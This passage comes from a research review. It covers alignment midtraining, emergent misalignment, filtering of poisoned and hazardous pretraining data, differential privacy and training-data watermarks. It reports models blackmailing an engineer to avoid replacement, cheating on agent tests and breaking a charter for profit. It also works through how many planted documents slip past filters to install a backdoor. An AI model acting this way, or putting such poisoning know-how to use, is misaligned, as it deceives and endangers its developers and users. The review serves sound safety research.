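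OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same documents on a stronger model, similar to the company's o4-mini. After pretraining, one version of the model trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AI, another trained on the same number of documents about misbehaving AI, and a third skipped this step. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

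On the multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, although the gaps were smaller than in the original experiment. In chat tests, the two versions with extra documents usually scored about the same, and at least as well as the version without them. There were exceptions: the version with documents about well-behaved AI did better on a test of blackmail, and the version with documents about misbehaving AI did better on a test of concern for human well-being. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, the three versions' average scores were statistically indistinguishable.

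OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, whether the AI in the text behaves well or badly. That would fit the similar chat scores, and it might also help explain why the smaller model trained on text about misbehaving AI improved after post-training. The researchers add that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic got better results with far less text. They tested the model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about admirable AI systems significantly reduced its misaligned choices, although the stories were not about blackmail or the other test situations. A larger collection combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's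 statement of the values it wants its models to have. Training on it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas most of the effect at OpenAI did not. The two companies used different models and tests, but the later training may be the most important difference. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct solutions. Anthropic's documents also gave more space to an AI's reasons and character than to its choice in a particular scenario.

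Kutasov and colleagues found that equal amounts of chat data, too, had very different effects. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of conversations and measured its average rate of misaligned choices in three dilemmas.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with an assistant that behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with an assistant that also reasons about ethics | 29 million | 3% |
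| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice was the least similar to the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the model had no tools. Yet it worked as well as a test-like dataset 28 times its size, and it gave the best overall result in a broader audit of the model's behaviour. The quality of the advice also mattered. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece to fit the constitution, and when they skipped that step, the rate of misaligned choices was 19%.

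### A few conflicting examples

Later training can also work against the documents. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who followed a charter for sharing work fairly among qualified crews, and another described clerks who maximised profit by hiring the cheapest crew.

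After midtraining on one set, each model went through general instruction tuning and then fine-tuning on 8,192 assignments. In every assignment, the crew the charter required was also the cheapest, so this fine-tuning taught the task without favouring either motive. The test used cases where the two motives led to different crews.

GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, followed the charter in 90% of test cases after 190 million tokens of midtraining on charter documents. A control model midtrained on unrelated text did so in 37%. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples with cases in which the assistant broke the charter to save money. The rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13% for the charter model and from 37% to 5% for the control. The reverse experiment had a weaker effect: 164 pro-charter examples cut the profit-trained model's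 rate of profitable choices from 92% to 46%.

The examples were 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so the 164 that favoured profit contained at most about a thousandth as much text as the midtraining dose. They made up 2% of the fine-tuning data, but this understates their influence because the other 8,028 examples were consistent with both motives. Every example that could distinguish between the motives therefore favoured profit. In another run, 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest favoured neither, but most of the benefit of midtraining still disappeared.

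Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and doses. The table shows how often each model followed the charter, with the control's rate in brackets.

| Model | Midtraining tokens about the charter | No conflicting examples | 164 conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 1 million | 18% (21%) | 7% (9%) |
| | 5 million | 39% (29%) | 7% (8%) |
| | 19 million | 49% (18%) | 9% (6%) |
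| | 50 million | 65% (22%) | 9% (8%) |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 5 million | 48% (40%) | 5% (4%) |
| | 19 million | 46% (32%) | 6% (5%) |
| | 50 million | 62% (26%) | 8% (6%) |
| | 190 million | 75% (43%) | 5% (10%) |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion parameters | 190 million | 90% (37%) | 13% (5%) |
| | 1 billion | 89% (not tested) | 17% (not tested) |

Without conflicting examples, larger doses generally had a larger effect, but the increase from 190 million tokens to 1 billion added nothing. With conflicting examples, no dose kept the rate above 17%. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model showed no effect from midtraining at any dose up to 50 million tokens. Most of these figures come from single training runs, and the controls for the 27-billion-parameter model ranged from 26% to 43%, so differences of about ten points may be due to chance.

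The change did not show up in conversation. The GLM model with 164 conflicting examples showed knowledge of the charter's rules, recited them and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as the model without those examples. A developer who tested only the model's statements about its values would have missed a fall of 77 percentage points in how often it acted on them.

Li and colleagues reported that Model Spec midtraining made models more resistant to opposing examples. The method trains a model on documents that explain the values behind a behaviour before fine-tuning it on examples of that behaviour. In their tests of harmful conduct by agents, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 68% of the time at first, 48% after fine-tuning alone, and 5% after midtraining and fine-tuning.

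Baines and colleagues reproduced these rates closely, then replaced part of the fine-tuning data, about 10,000 examples, with answers that opposed the specification. With 2% opposing answers, the model misbehaved 31% of the time if it had gone through midtraining and 65% if it had not. At 20%, the midtrained model's rate was back to 67%. Another model, Qwen3-32B, returned to its original rate only when 80% of the answers opposed the specification.

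Midtraining therefore gave much more protection against a 2% dose here than it did in the trading experiment. One reason may be that the other 98% of the examples supported the specification, whereas the ordinary trading examples supported neither motive.

### Rules that fine-tuning leaves out

Developers hope midtraining will cover situations they can't demonstrate. Baines and colleagues tested this with midtraining documents that described all seven of the charter's rules for choosing a crew. They then fine-tuned the models on cases that depended on only five of those rules. The models learned those five almost perfectly with or without midtraining. On cases that depended on the other two, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time with charter midtraining and 19% without it. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

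Some of that gain came from documents that worked through examples of the two missing rules. When the researchers replaced these with general descriptions of the same length, the gain shrank in both models. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, they also removed worked examples of every rule from the documents and fine-tuned it on the neutral assignments. This model followed the charter in 37% of cases, compared with 65% when the documents included examples and 22% for the control.

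In Hu and colleagues' agent experiments, by contrast, documents that stated a rule worked far better than demonstrations. But those demonstrations were conversations, whereas these worked examples appeared in reports and memos that also explained the rule. Prose that combines an explanation with a concrete case may be more effective than either alone.

The charter documents affected models' choices much less after reinforcement learning on the neutral assignments than after supervised fine-tuning. In a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first, they raised the rate of charter choices by only 8 points over the control. A version that reasoned first often used ideas from the charter to narrow the options, and sometimes quoted it, but still chose the profitable crew.

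The researchers found similar limits with Python 4, an invented programming language. Midtraining documents described all of its rules, but the fine-tuning examples used only some of them. As fine-tuning continued, models of every size tested used the rules missing from those examples less often. Reinforcement learning on a reasoning model worked better, but the model's use of the missing rules levelled off at about 20%, while its use of the demonstrated rules rose above 70%.

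It can also be hard to tell whether midtraining changes what a model learns from later examples or simply adds an effect of its own. Li and colleagues had midtrained models on documents linking cream cheese to either affordability or America, then fine-tuned them to favour cream cheese. If the documents shape what the fine-tuning teaches, the combination should move the model's wider values by more than the sum of the two separate effects:

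$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{fine-tuning only}} - T_{\text{midtraining only}} + T_{\text{neither}} > 0$$

Here $T$ is how strongly the model favours affordability or America. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models, which gave twelve values of this expression. Six were clearly above zero, one was marginally so, and the other five could have been due to chance.

### Narrow harmful data that spreads

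Fine-tuning a model on a small amount of harmful data can change much more than the behaviour shown in that data. For example, models fine-tuned only to write insecure code have endorsed extremist politics and AI dominance. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built twelve sets of about 4,100 harmful examples, one for each combination of three subjects and four tasks. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately on four of the sets, then tested it on medical and sports prompts that asked for advice or a critique. The average rate of misaligned answers rose from 7% to between 81% and 86%. In general, misalignment spread more easily to new subjects than to new tasks, so training on bad medical advice was more likely to produce bad financial advice than bad medical summaries.

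In this standard design, every fine-tuning example is harmful, so it can't give a threshold for the harmful share. Baines and colleagues came closer to a dose study by mixing opposing answers into Li's data. In a model without midtraining, about 200 opposing answers among 10,000 examples undid nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning. However, those answers covered the same broad range of questions as the good ones. The result therefore shows that a small amount of opposing data can have a large effect, but not how far the effect would spread if the data covered only a narrow range of questions.

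Askin and colleagues varied the share of misaligned examples in pretraining, using a small model and artificial sequences of symbols. Each task had two valid answers, one of which they labelled misaligned. After pretraining, they trained the model to give the aligned answers in every subject, then the misaligned answers in one. When they raised the misaligned share of pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, the later spread of misaligned answers to other subjects rose from 7% to 15% for the hardest task and stayed between 15% and 18% for the easiest. These pretraining shares are far higher than in any web corpus, and the symbols had no harmful content.

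Counting only harmful examples can also underestimate how much of the training text causes misalignment, because text that looks harmless can cause it too. Askin and colleagues had misaligned models answer harmless prompts, removed every answer that a judging model considered even slightly misaligned, and fine-tuned fresh copies of the original model on the rest. With about 1,200 answers in each of three passes, the copies' average rate of misaligned answers rose from 7% to 58%. Answers to 7,500 mathematics problems raised it only to 26%. The effects of good data spread at least as easily, and in most cases fine-tuning a misaligned model on good examples of any one task in any one subject brought the rate close to zero.

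### More documents, weaker protection

Midtraining might also prevent this kind of spread. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) wrote documents about a quarantine mode, marked by an invented word, in which AI systems may misbehave for research purposes. The documents presented the same systems as safe outside this mode. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of these documents, then fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations containing risky advice, with prompts that placed it in quarantine mode.

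When the team tested the model outside that mode, it gave misaligned answers to 21% of questions like those in the fine-tuning data, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but no midtraining. On a wider set of tests, the rates were 17% and 41%. The team then trained nine models on doses from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens. The smallest dose had little effect. The best results came from 300 million tokens, with rates of 26% on questions like the fine-tuning data and 19% on the wider tests. At 1.8 billion tokens, those rates were 38% and 26%, still better than with no midtraining but clearly worse than at 300 million.

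The two models with 300 million tokens differed by five points on the first measure and two on the second, so the increases of twelve and seven points are probably more than chance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the increases occur because every document both describes bad behaviour and restricts it to one mode, and models often learn a statement while neglecting a denial or condition attached to it. Beyond some dose, models may learn the behaviour from additional documents better than they learn the restriction.

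The best dose for one model may not suit another. The same recipe was ineffective in a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results in one with 550 billion. The restriction was also imperfect. When the prompt mentioned "quarantine" in ordinary English, without the invented word, the two rates rose to 51% and 37%.

Telling the model to give dangerous advice in its fine-tuning prompts worked as well as midtraining or better. Once those prompts were removed, the model misbehaved less on similar questions than it did with midtraining, and about equally on the wider tests. This method needs no midtraining documents, because the model already understands the instruction.

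### Early, broad text and late, specific data

Later training can weaken a value without contradicting it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI systems with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% when it was trained instead on a similar number of questions and answers. The documents contained at least 16 times as many tokens, so this was not a fair comparison of formats.

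The scores were 48% and 42% after 2,500 unrelated fine-tuning examples, and both were 52% after 5,000. The documents in this experiment came after the model had learned to act as an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs before. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that this order could explain why the effect faded much faster. The dose was also about a thousand times smaller than in the original pretraining experiment, and the test had only 26 questions.

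Early documents have had the most influence where later training left a choice open. The neutral trading examples did not show the clerk's motive, so the midtraining documents largely determined it. Tice and colleagues used post-training safety data that mostly concerned other dangers, which may be why so much of the early documents' effect survived. When later examples addressed the same choice, a few hundred of them could outweigh hundreds of millions of tokens of early documents.

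Data added late in training can also have broad effects. Training on the advice conversations of Kutasov and colleagues improved behaviour in situations the conversations did not depict. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including some on subjects not used in training. A developer can therefore get broad effects without changing the pretraining corpus, and can adjust the later data without another pretraining run.

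## How complete must filtering be?

A developer who wants to remove a signal usually runs a classifier or a keyword search over the corpus and deletes the flagged documents. The filter's recall is the share of unwanted documents it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable documents it deletes. Making the filter stricter generally raises both.

Suppose an attacker plants $N$ poisoned documents and the filter has recall $r$, so that $(1-r)N$ of them survive. If 250 survivors are enough to plant a backdoor, the developer needs

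$$(1-r)N < 250, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r > 1 - \frac{250}{N}$$

The table also gives the recall that would leave only 100 documents, the number at which the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues failed.

| Poisoned documents planted | Recall that leaves 250 | Recall that leaves 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.75% | 99.9% |

This arithmetic assumes that the threshold is a constant number of documents, which experiments have shown only for simple backdoors in corpora of up to 260 billion tokens. It also assumes that a filter's recall is fixed, but one attacker's documents tend to resemble each other, so a real filter might catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

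When the target is rare, catching nearly all of it means deleting many clean documents too. The pool for Olmo 3 held 9.97 billion documents, so a filter with a false positive rate of 1% would delete about 100 million clean documents to remove a few thousand poisoned ones.

The filters that developers already use to select high-quality text do little to remove poisoned data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compares three published collections of poisoned data with clean versions of the same data. The share that survived filtering never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points between the two versions. A popular quality classifier also accepted 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain, a project that supplies corrupted text to AI crawlers, but only 11.2% of ordinary English web pages. Filtering with that classifier would make the poison almost four times as common relative to ordinary pages.

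Filters built to find poison can do much better. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports an average recall of 98.4% across 19 poisoned multimodal datasets, with a false positive rate of 5.4%. Three rival filters had average recalls between 7% and 47%. If a filter caught 98.4% of poisoned documents, an attacker would have to plant about 15,600 for 250 to survive. At 90% recall, TraceGuard's lowest result, 2,500 would be enough. These figures may not apply to web text, where the filter can't compare a document with an accompanying image. Hu and colleagues expect their agent backdoor to be especially hard to filter because its documents state a rule in ordinary prose.

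### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering has worked better against knowledge that is spread over many documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of selected text. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about related biology that serves as a safe substitute for testing dangerous knowledge directly.

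The team extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. Their strong filter deleted everything flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in the later stage. A weaker version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that had been flagged in the later stage, and deleted 4.96% of all documents in that stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. All the models trained on the same number of tokens.

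Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing would score 25%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version of the test that scored each answer separately, so the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. The team found no overall loss from filtering on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

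The main advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing post-training defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.

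O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for anyone who can fine-tune a model. They suggest that suitable text may be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering also gave no protection when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped in that case, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

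Slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge is absent. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a change to the unfiltered model's parameters that left its outputs the same. Under one fine-tuning budget, the altered model relearned more slowly than the strongly filtered one, even though its training data included everything the filter removed.

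### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A single document can contain both unwanted and useful text, so a document filter has to either delete some useful text or leave some unwanted text in. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge but keep biology knowledge in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

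In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but it was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced each medical token. At the same level of damage to medical knowledge, filtering tokens damaged biology knowledge less than filtering documents did.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, replacing tokens was equivalent to cutting computation by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for filtering documents. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Its scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

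Removing knowledge did not make the model harder to control. When the researchers later trained models to refuse medical questions, the model trained with placeholders refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### When a filter misses some of the text

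Even the best token classifier disagreed with Rathi and Radford's reference labels on 11% of tokens. To test the effect of such errors, they flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and trained new models. Small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but mattered less when it was high. A developer can compensate for errors by making the filter stricter, but this deletes more useful text. The deletions hurt larger models less because they could learn the other subjects from the remaining text, but stricter filtering still lowered performance in every case.

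In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. They varied the filter's recall, which is the share of Spanish text it caught. The filter's advantage shrank quickly when it missed even a small share.

One study compared filtering with a method that confines knowledge to a removable part of the model. The developer reserves a few parameters for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as being about that subject can change only those parameters, which the developer sets to zero after training. When the unwanted subject was Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text could change the whole model, but it mostly changed the reserved part because that part had already specialised in Spanish.

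In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the researchers removed the reserved parameters, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, all 144 million tokens would have had a lasting effect.

The advantage was smaller with real labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's own topic classifier. With their method, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology in later fine-tuning to return to the unfiltered level, compared with 85 million after filtering out biology articles alone. Filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science too raised the latter figure to 92 million. Their method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5%.

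*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method that uses separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. It scored removal by the fraction of its training an unfiltered model would need to perform equally well on the removed subject, so a lower score is better. With accurate labels, the method roughly matched filtering in an 800-million-parameter model. When half of the labels were missing, the relevant text left in the training data was enough to undo most of the benefit of filtering, which scored 0.85, compared with 0.60 for the modular method.

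Missed examples also matter in fine-tuning. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), examples of an unwanted trait come with a special prompt, so that the model learns not to show the trait without the prompt. When 5% of those examples, about 60, lacked the prompt, the average score for unwanted behaviour rose from 22 to 30. When half lacked it, the score rose to 59, so a tenth as many misses produced about a fifth of the increase.

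Most of these experiments chose the missed examples at random, but a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) addresses this problem in reinforcement learning, using an 8-billion-parameter model and monitors with systematic blind spots.

### The effect of model size

Filtering appears to work better in larger models, at least before any attempt to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford found this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues found it in models of 50 million to 5 billion. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on every subject mainly by learning general features of language, which they can still learn from filtered text. Larger models gain more from text on the subject itself, so they lose more when it is missing.

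Results on resistance to retraining are less encouraging. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much medical text it took to bring a filtered model's error on medical papers back to the level of an unfiltered model. It compared two kinds of filtering with unlearning, which suppresses knowledge after pretraining. The paper's own method filters out documents, then uses some of them once every 50 pretraining steps to worsen the model's predictions on medical text.

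| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering plus unlearning | Document filtering plus suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

The figures are the tokens of medical text needed to undo each method. For document filtering, the number fell slightly as models grew, although larger models had trained on more text. Only suppression became much harder to undo as models grew. The trends for token filtering and suppression are less certain because their settings changed at the largest model size.

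Here 100,000 tokens could undo filtering, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 300 million. Differences between the tests probably explain much of this gap. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, but answering specialised questions requires particular facts. A figure for how much text undoes filtering therefore means little unless the test is specified.

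The trend could still reverse at the largest scales. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through. Shilov and colleagues cite the constant-count poisoning result as a reason to expect larger models to need more accurate filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers' documentation often omits how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily check how well commercial filters perform.

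### Why a backdoor is harder to filter than a subject

Shilov and colleagues give the recall of the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* as 98%, although more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Filtering at that recall weakened the models' knowledge considerably. If an attacker planted 12,500 poisoned documents, the same recall would leave 250 of them in the corpus.

The same recall can have different results depending on whether the documents teach many things or one. Suppose that 100,000 documents teach 1,000 separate facts, with 100 documents for each. A filter with 98% recall leaves 2,000 documents, or an average of two per fact. If memorisation works roughly as it did in the Hubble models, which often needed 16 copies of a text to recall its details, the model will learn few of the facts well. If the 100,000 documents all teach one backdoor instead, the 2,000 remaining documents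 all teach the same rule, and there are eight times as many of them as the 250 that were enough for Souly and colleagues.

Gu and colleagues' threshold law supports the same conclusion. Cutting a fact's frequency to a fiftieth can put it below the threshold at which a model of a given size learns it, but a simple backdoor may have a much lower threshold. Partial success also helps less against backdoors. A model that knows half as much biology is less useful to someone seeking a weapon, while a backdoor that works on half of its triggers is still dangerous. Scientists don't write papers to evade filters, but an attacker can reword the planted documents or add more of them.

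A widely discussed fact can remain in thousands of documents after filtering, and some harmful tasks may depend on only one or two missing facts. Filtering can also fail to prevent a general tendency, because a model can pick it up from many kinds of text. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. However, removing discussion of AI did reduce misaligned choices in the experiment by Tice and colleagues.

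Even a filter that catches every example it targets may not remove the unwanted behaviour. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators trained on data with no images classed as unsafe still produced unsafe images 13% to 23% of the time. The few unsafe images that the safety filter had missed could not explain this. Fine-tuning on only safe images then raised the rate further.

### Limiting the influence of each example

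A developer could avoid having to detect poisoned examples by limiting how much any one example can affect the model. Differential privacy does this by capping each example's effect on a training step and adding random noise. Researchers developed it to protect personal data, but it also limits the effect of poisoned examples.

Let $A(D)$ be the model that results from training on dataset $D$, and let $O$ be any set of possible models, such as all those with a certain backdoor. Training is differentially private, with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if for any two datasets $D_0$ and $D_1$ that differ in one example,

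$$\Pr[A(D_1) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D_0) \in O] + \delta$$

The probabilities come from the randomness of training. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that one example can make less difference. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the guarantee extends to poisoning with several examples. Applying the inequality $k$ times, once for each poisoned example, gives

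$$\Pr[A(D_k) \in O] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D_0) \in O] + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained in this way from the start. Its guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2.0$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. For $k = 250$ poisoned sequences, $k\varepsilon$ is 500, and $e^{500}$ is about $10^{217}$. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound does not rule out any change in the model's behaviour.

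The guarantee stops giving any protection well before 250 poisoned sequences. If a model trained on clean data would never have the backdoor, the first term is zero, and the bound limits the chance of a backdoor to 0.8% with 10 poisoned sequences, 6% with 11 and 46% with 12. With 13 or more, it gives no protection. To keep $k\varepsilon$ at 1 for 250 sequences, $\varepsilon$ would have to be 0.004, which is 1/500 of VaultGemma's.

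Documents and sequences are also different units. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, enough to fill at least 410 of VaultGemma's sequences. The training mixture could include a document up to seven times, and each repeat counts separately under the guarantee.

An attack may fail even when the guarantee is empty, because the bound covers the worst possible case. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019), actual attacks did less damage than the theory allowed, but they worked once the attacker could poison enough examples. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes earlier research in which noisy training gave some protection against some kinds of poisoning but did poorly against backdoors. VaultGemma's developers detected no memorised training text but did not report a poisoning test.

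The protection also makes the model less capable. VaultGemma scored 11% on a trivia test, compared with 40% for a similar-sized Gemma 3 model trained without differential privacy. VaultGemma's developers estimate that it is about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier.

Another kind of defence splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and chooses answers by majority vote, or by plurality when there are more than two options. A poisoned document can affect only the model trained on its part. In the worst case, it moves one vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. An answer is certain to survive $k$ poisoned documents if it leads by at least $2k+1$ votes. Withstanding 250 documents this way takes a lead of 501 votes, and so at least 501 models, each trained on a small fraction of the data. *Certified Robustness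 to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) warns that such defences can require thousands of models and thousands of times more data than a single model would need. Generated text is even harder to protect, because changing one token affects all the tokens after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, instead certify that an attacker can't make the models produce a particular harmful phrase. They certified more than 90% of cases against nine poisoned examples, but running many models for every answer remained slow.

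## How often must a mark appear before training on it can be proved?

Rights holders who can't stop a developer from copying their work may still want evidence of the copying. An ownership mark can provide it, but only if the test for the mark rules out chance as an explanation for the result.

### Drawing one mark from many

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) describe such a test for random strings of characters in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*. The owner of a collection picks one string at random from a large set, adds it to every document in the collection and leaves the other strings unpublished. To test a model, the owner measures its loss on the published string and on many of the unused ones. A lower loss means the model gives the string a higher probability. If the model never trained on the published string, that string's loss is equally likely to rank anywhere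 among the others.

Suppose there are $m$ unused marks, and $b$ of them have a loss at least as low as the published one. The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

With 999 unused marks, the published mark has one chance in 1,000 of coming first by luck, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. If nine unused marks score at least as well, the p-value is 0.01. An owner who tests 100 works and wants at most a 5% chance of any false positive can require a p-value of 0.0005 or less for each. That takes at least 1,999 unused marks per work, but testing them only requires extra queries to the model.

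The ranking can't show how far ahead the published mark is, so the team also report a z-score:

$$z = \frac{L_{\text{mark}} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $L_{\text{mark}}$ is the loss on the published mark, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses on the unused marks. A z-score of −2 corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.05 if the losses on the unused marks follow a normal distribution. The ranking doesn't require this assumption. Marking more documents lowers $L_{\text{mark}}$. A longer mark reduces $\sigma$, because the loss is an average over more tokens. If the tokens' losses were independent, a mark four times as long would halve $\sigma$ and double the z-score for the same drop in loss.

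### Why the draw must be random

Many earlier tests, known as membership inference attacks, check whether a model's loss on an existing text is suspiciously low, without a random draw. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that a low loss can't be convincing evidence that the model was trained on the text, because nobody knows what the loss would have been otherwise.

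A common method compares articles suspected of being in the training data with articles published after the developer stopped collecting data. But later articles mention later events, so a model may predict an older article better even if it never trained on it. Using only articles from just before and just after the cutoff makes the two groups more alike. However, the developer may have last collected from a given source years before the cutoff, or added newer data without announcing it.

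Unpublished drafts are also a flawed comparison, because a model can learn about the published version from other texts. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on none of the books would still assign the published name a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, encyclopaedia articles and fan pages about Harry Potter.

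To measure the false positive rate of these tests directly, an owner would have to retrain the model many times without the disputed text. Drawing the mark at random makes this unnecessary. In any fixed model, at most $k$ of the possible marks can rank in the top $k$. If there are $|\mathcal{X}|$ possible marks, the chance of drawing one of those is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$, however the developer trained the model.

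The argument holds only if the choice of mark did not affect the training data in any other way, so the mark should be a meaningless string that nobody would quote or discuss. Even then, a positive result doesn't show where the developer found the mark, because any other website that copied the owner's page probably copied the mark too.

### Repeated strings in pretraining

Wei, Wang and Jia found little benefit in marking more than about 200 documents for models with 70 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens. They then kept the number of marked documents at 256, each with an 80-character string, and enlarged the corpus to as much as 12 billion tokens. The mark's effect on the 70-million-parameter model weakened, but the loss on the mark barely changed in a 410-million-parameter model.

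They also tested BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, without planting anything. Its training data already contained hashes, which are random-looking strings of hexadecimal digits that software computes from files. The team could reliably detect a hash once it occurred more than about 90 times in some 366 billion tokens. Length made a large difference. One 128-digit hash had a z-score below −10 after only 12 occurrences, whereas 32-digit hashes had strong scores only above 100 occurrences. Two long hashes had weak scores despite many occurrences, because most of these were in the same document and so reached the model in few training batches. Souly and colleagues likewise found that poison was less efficient when they packed it into fewer batches.

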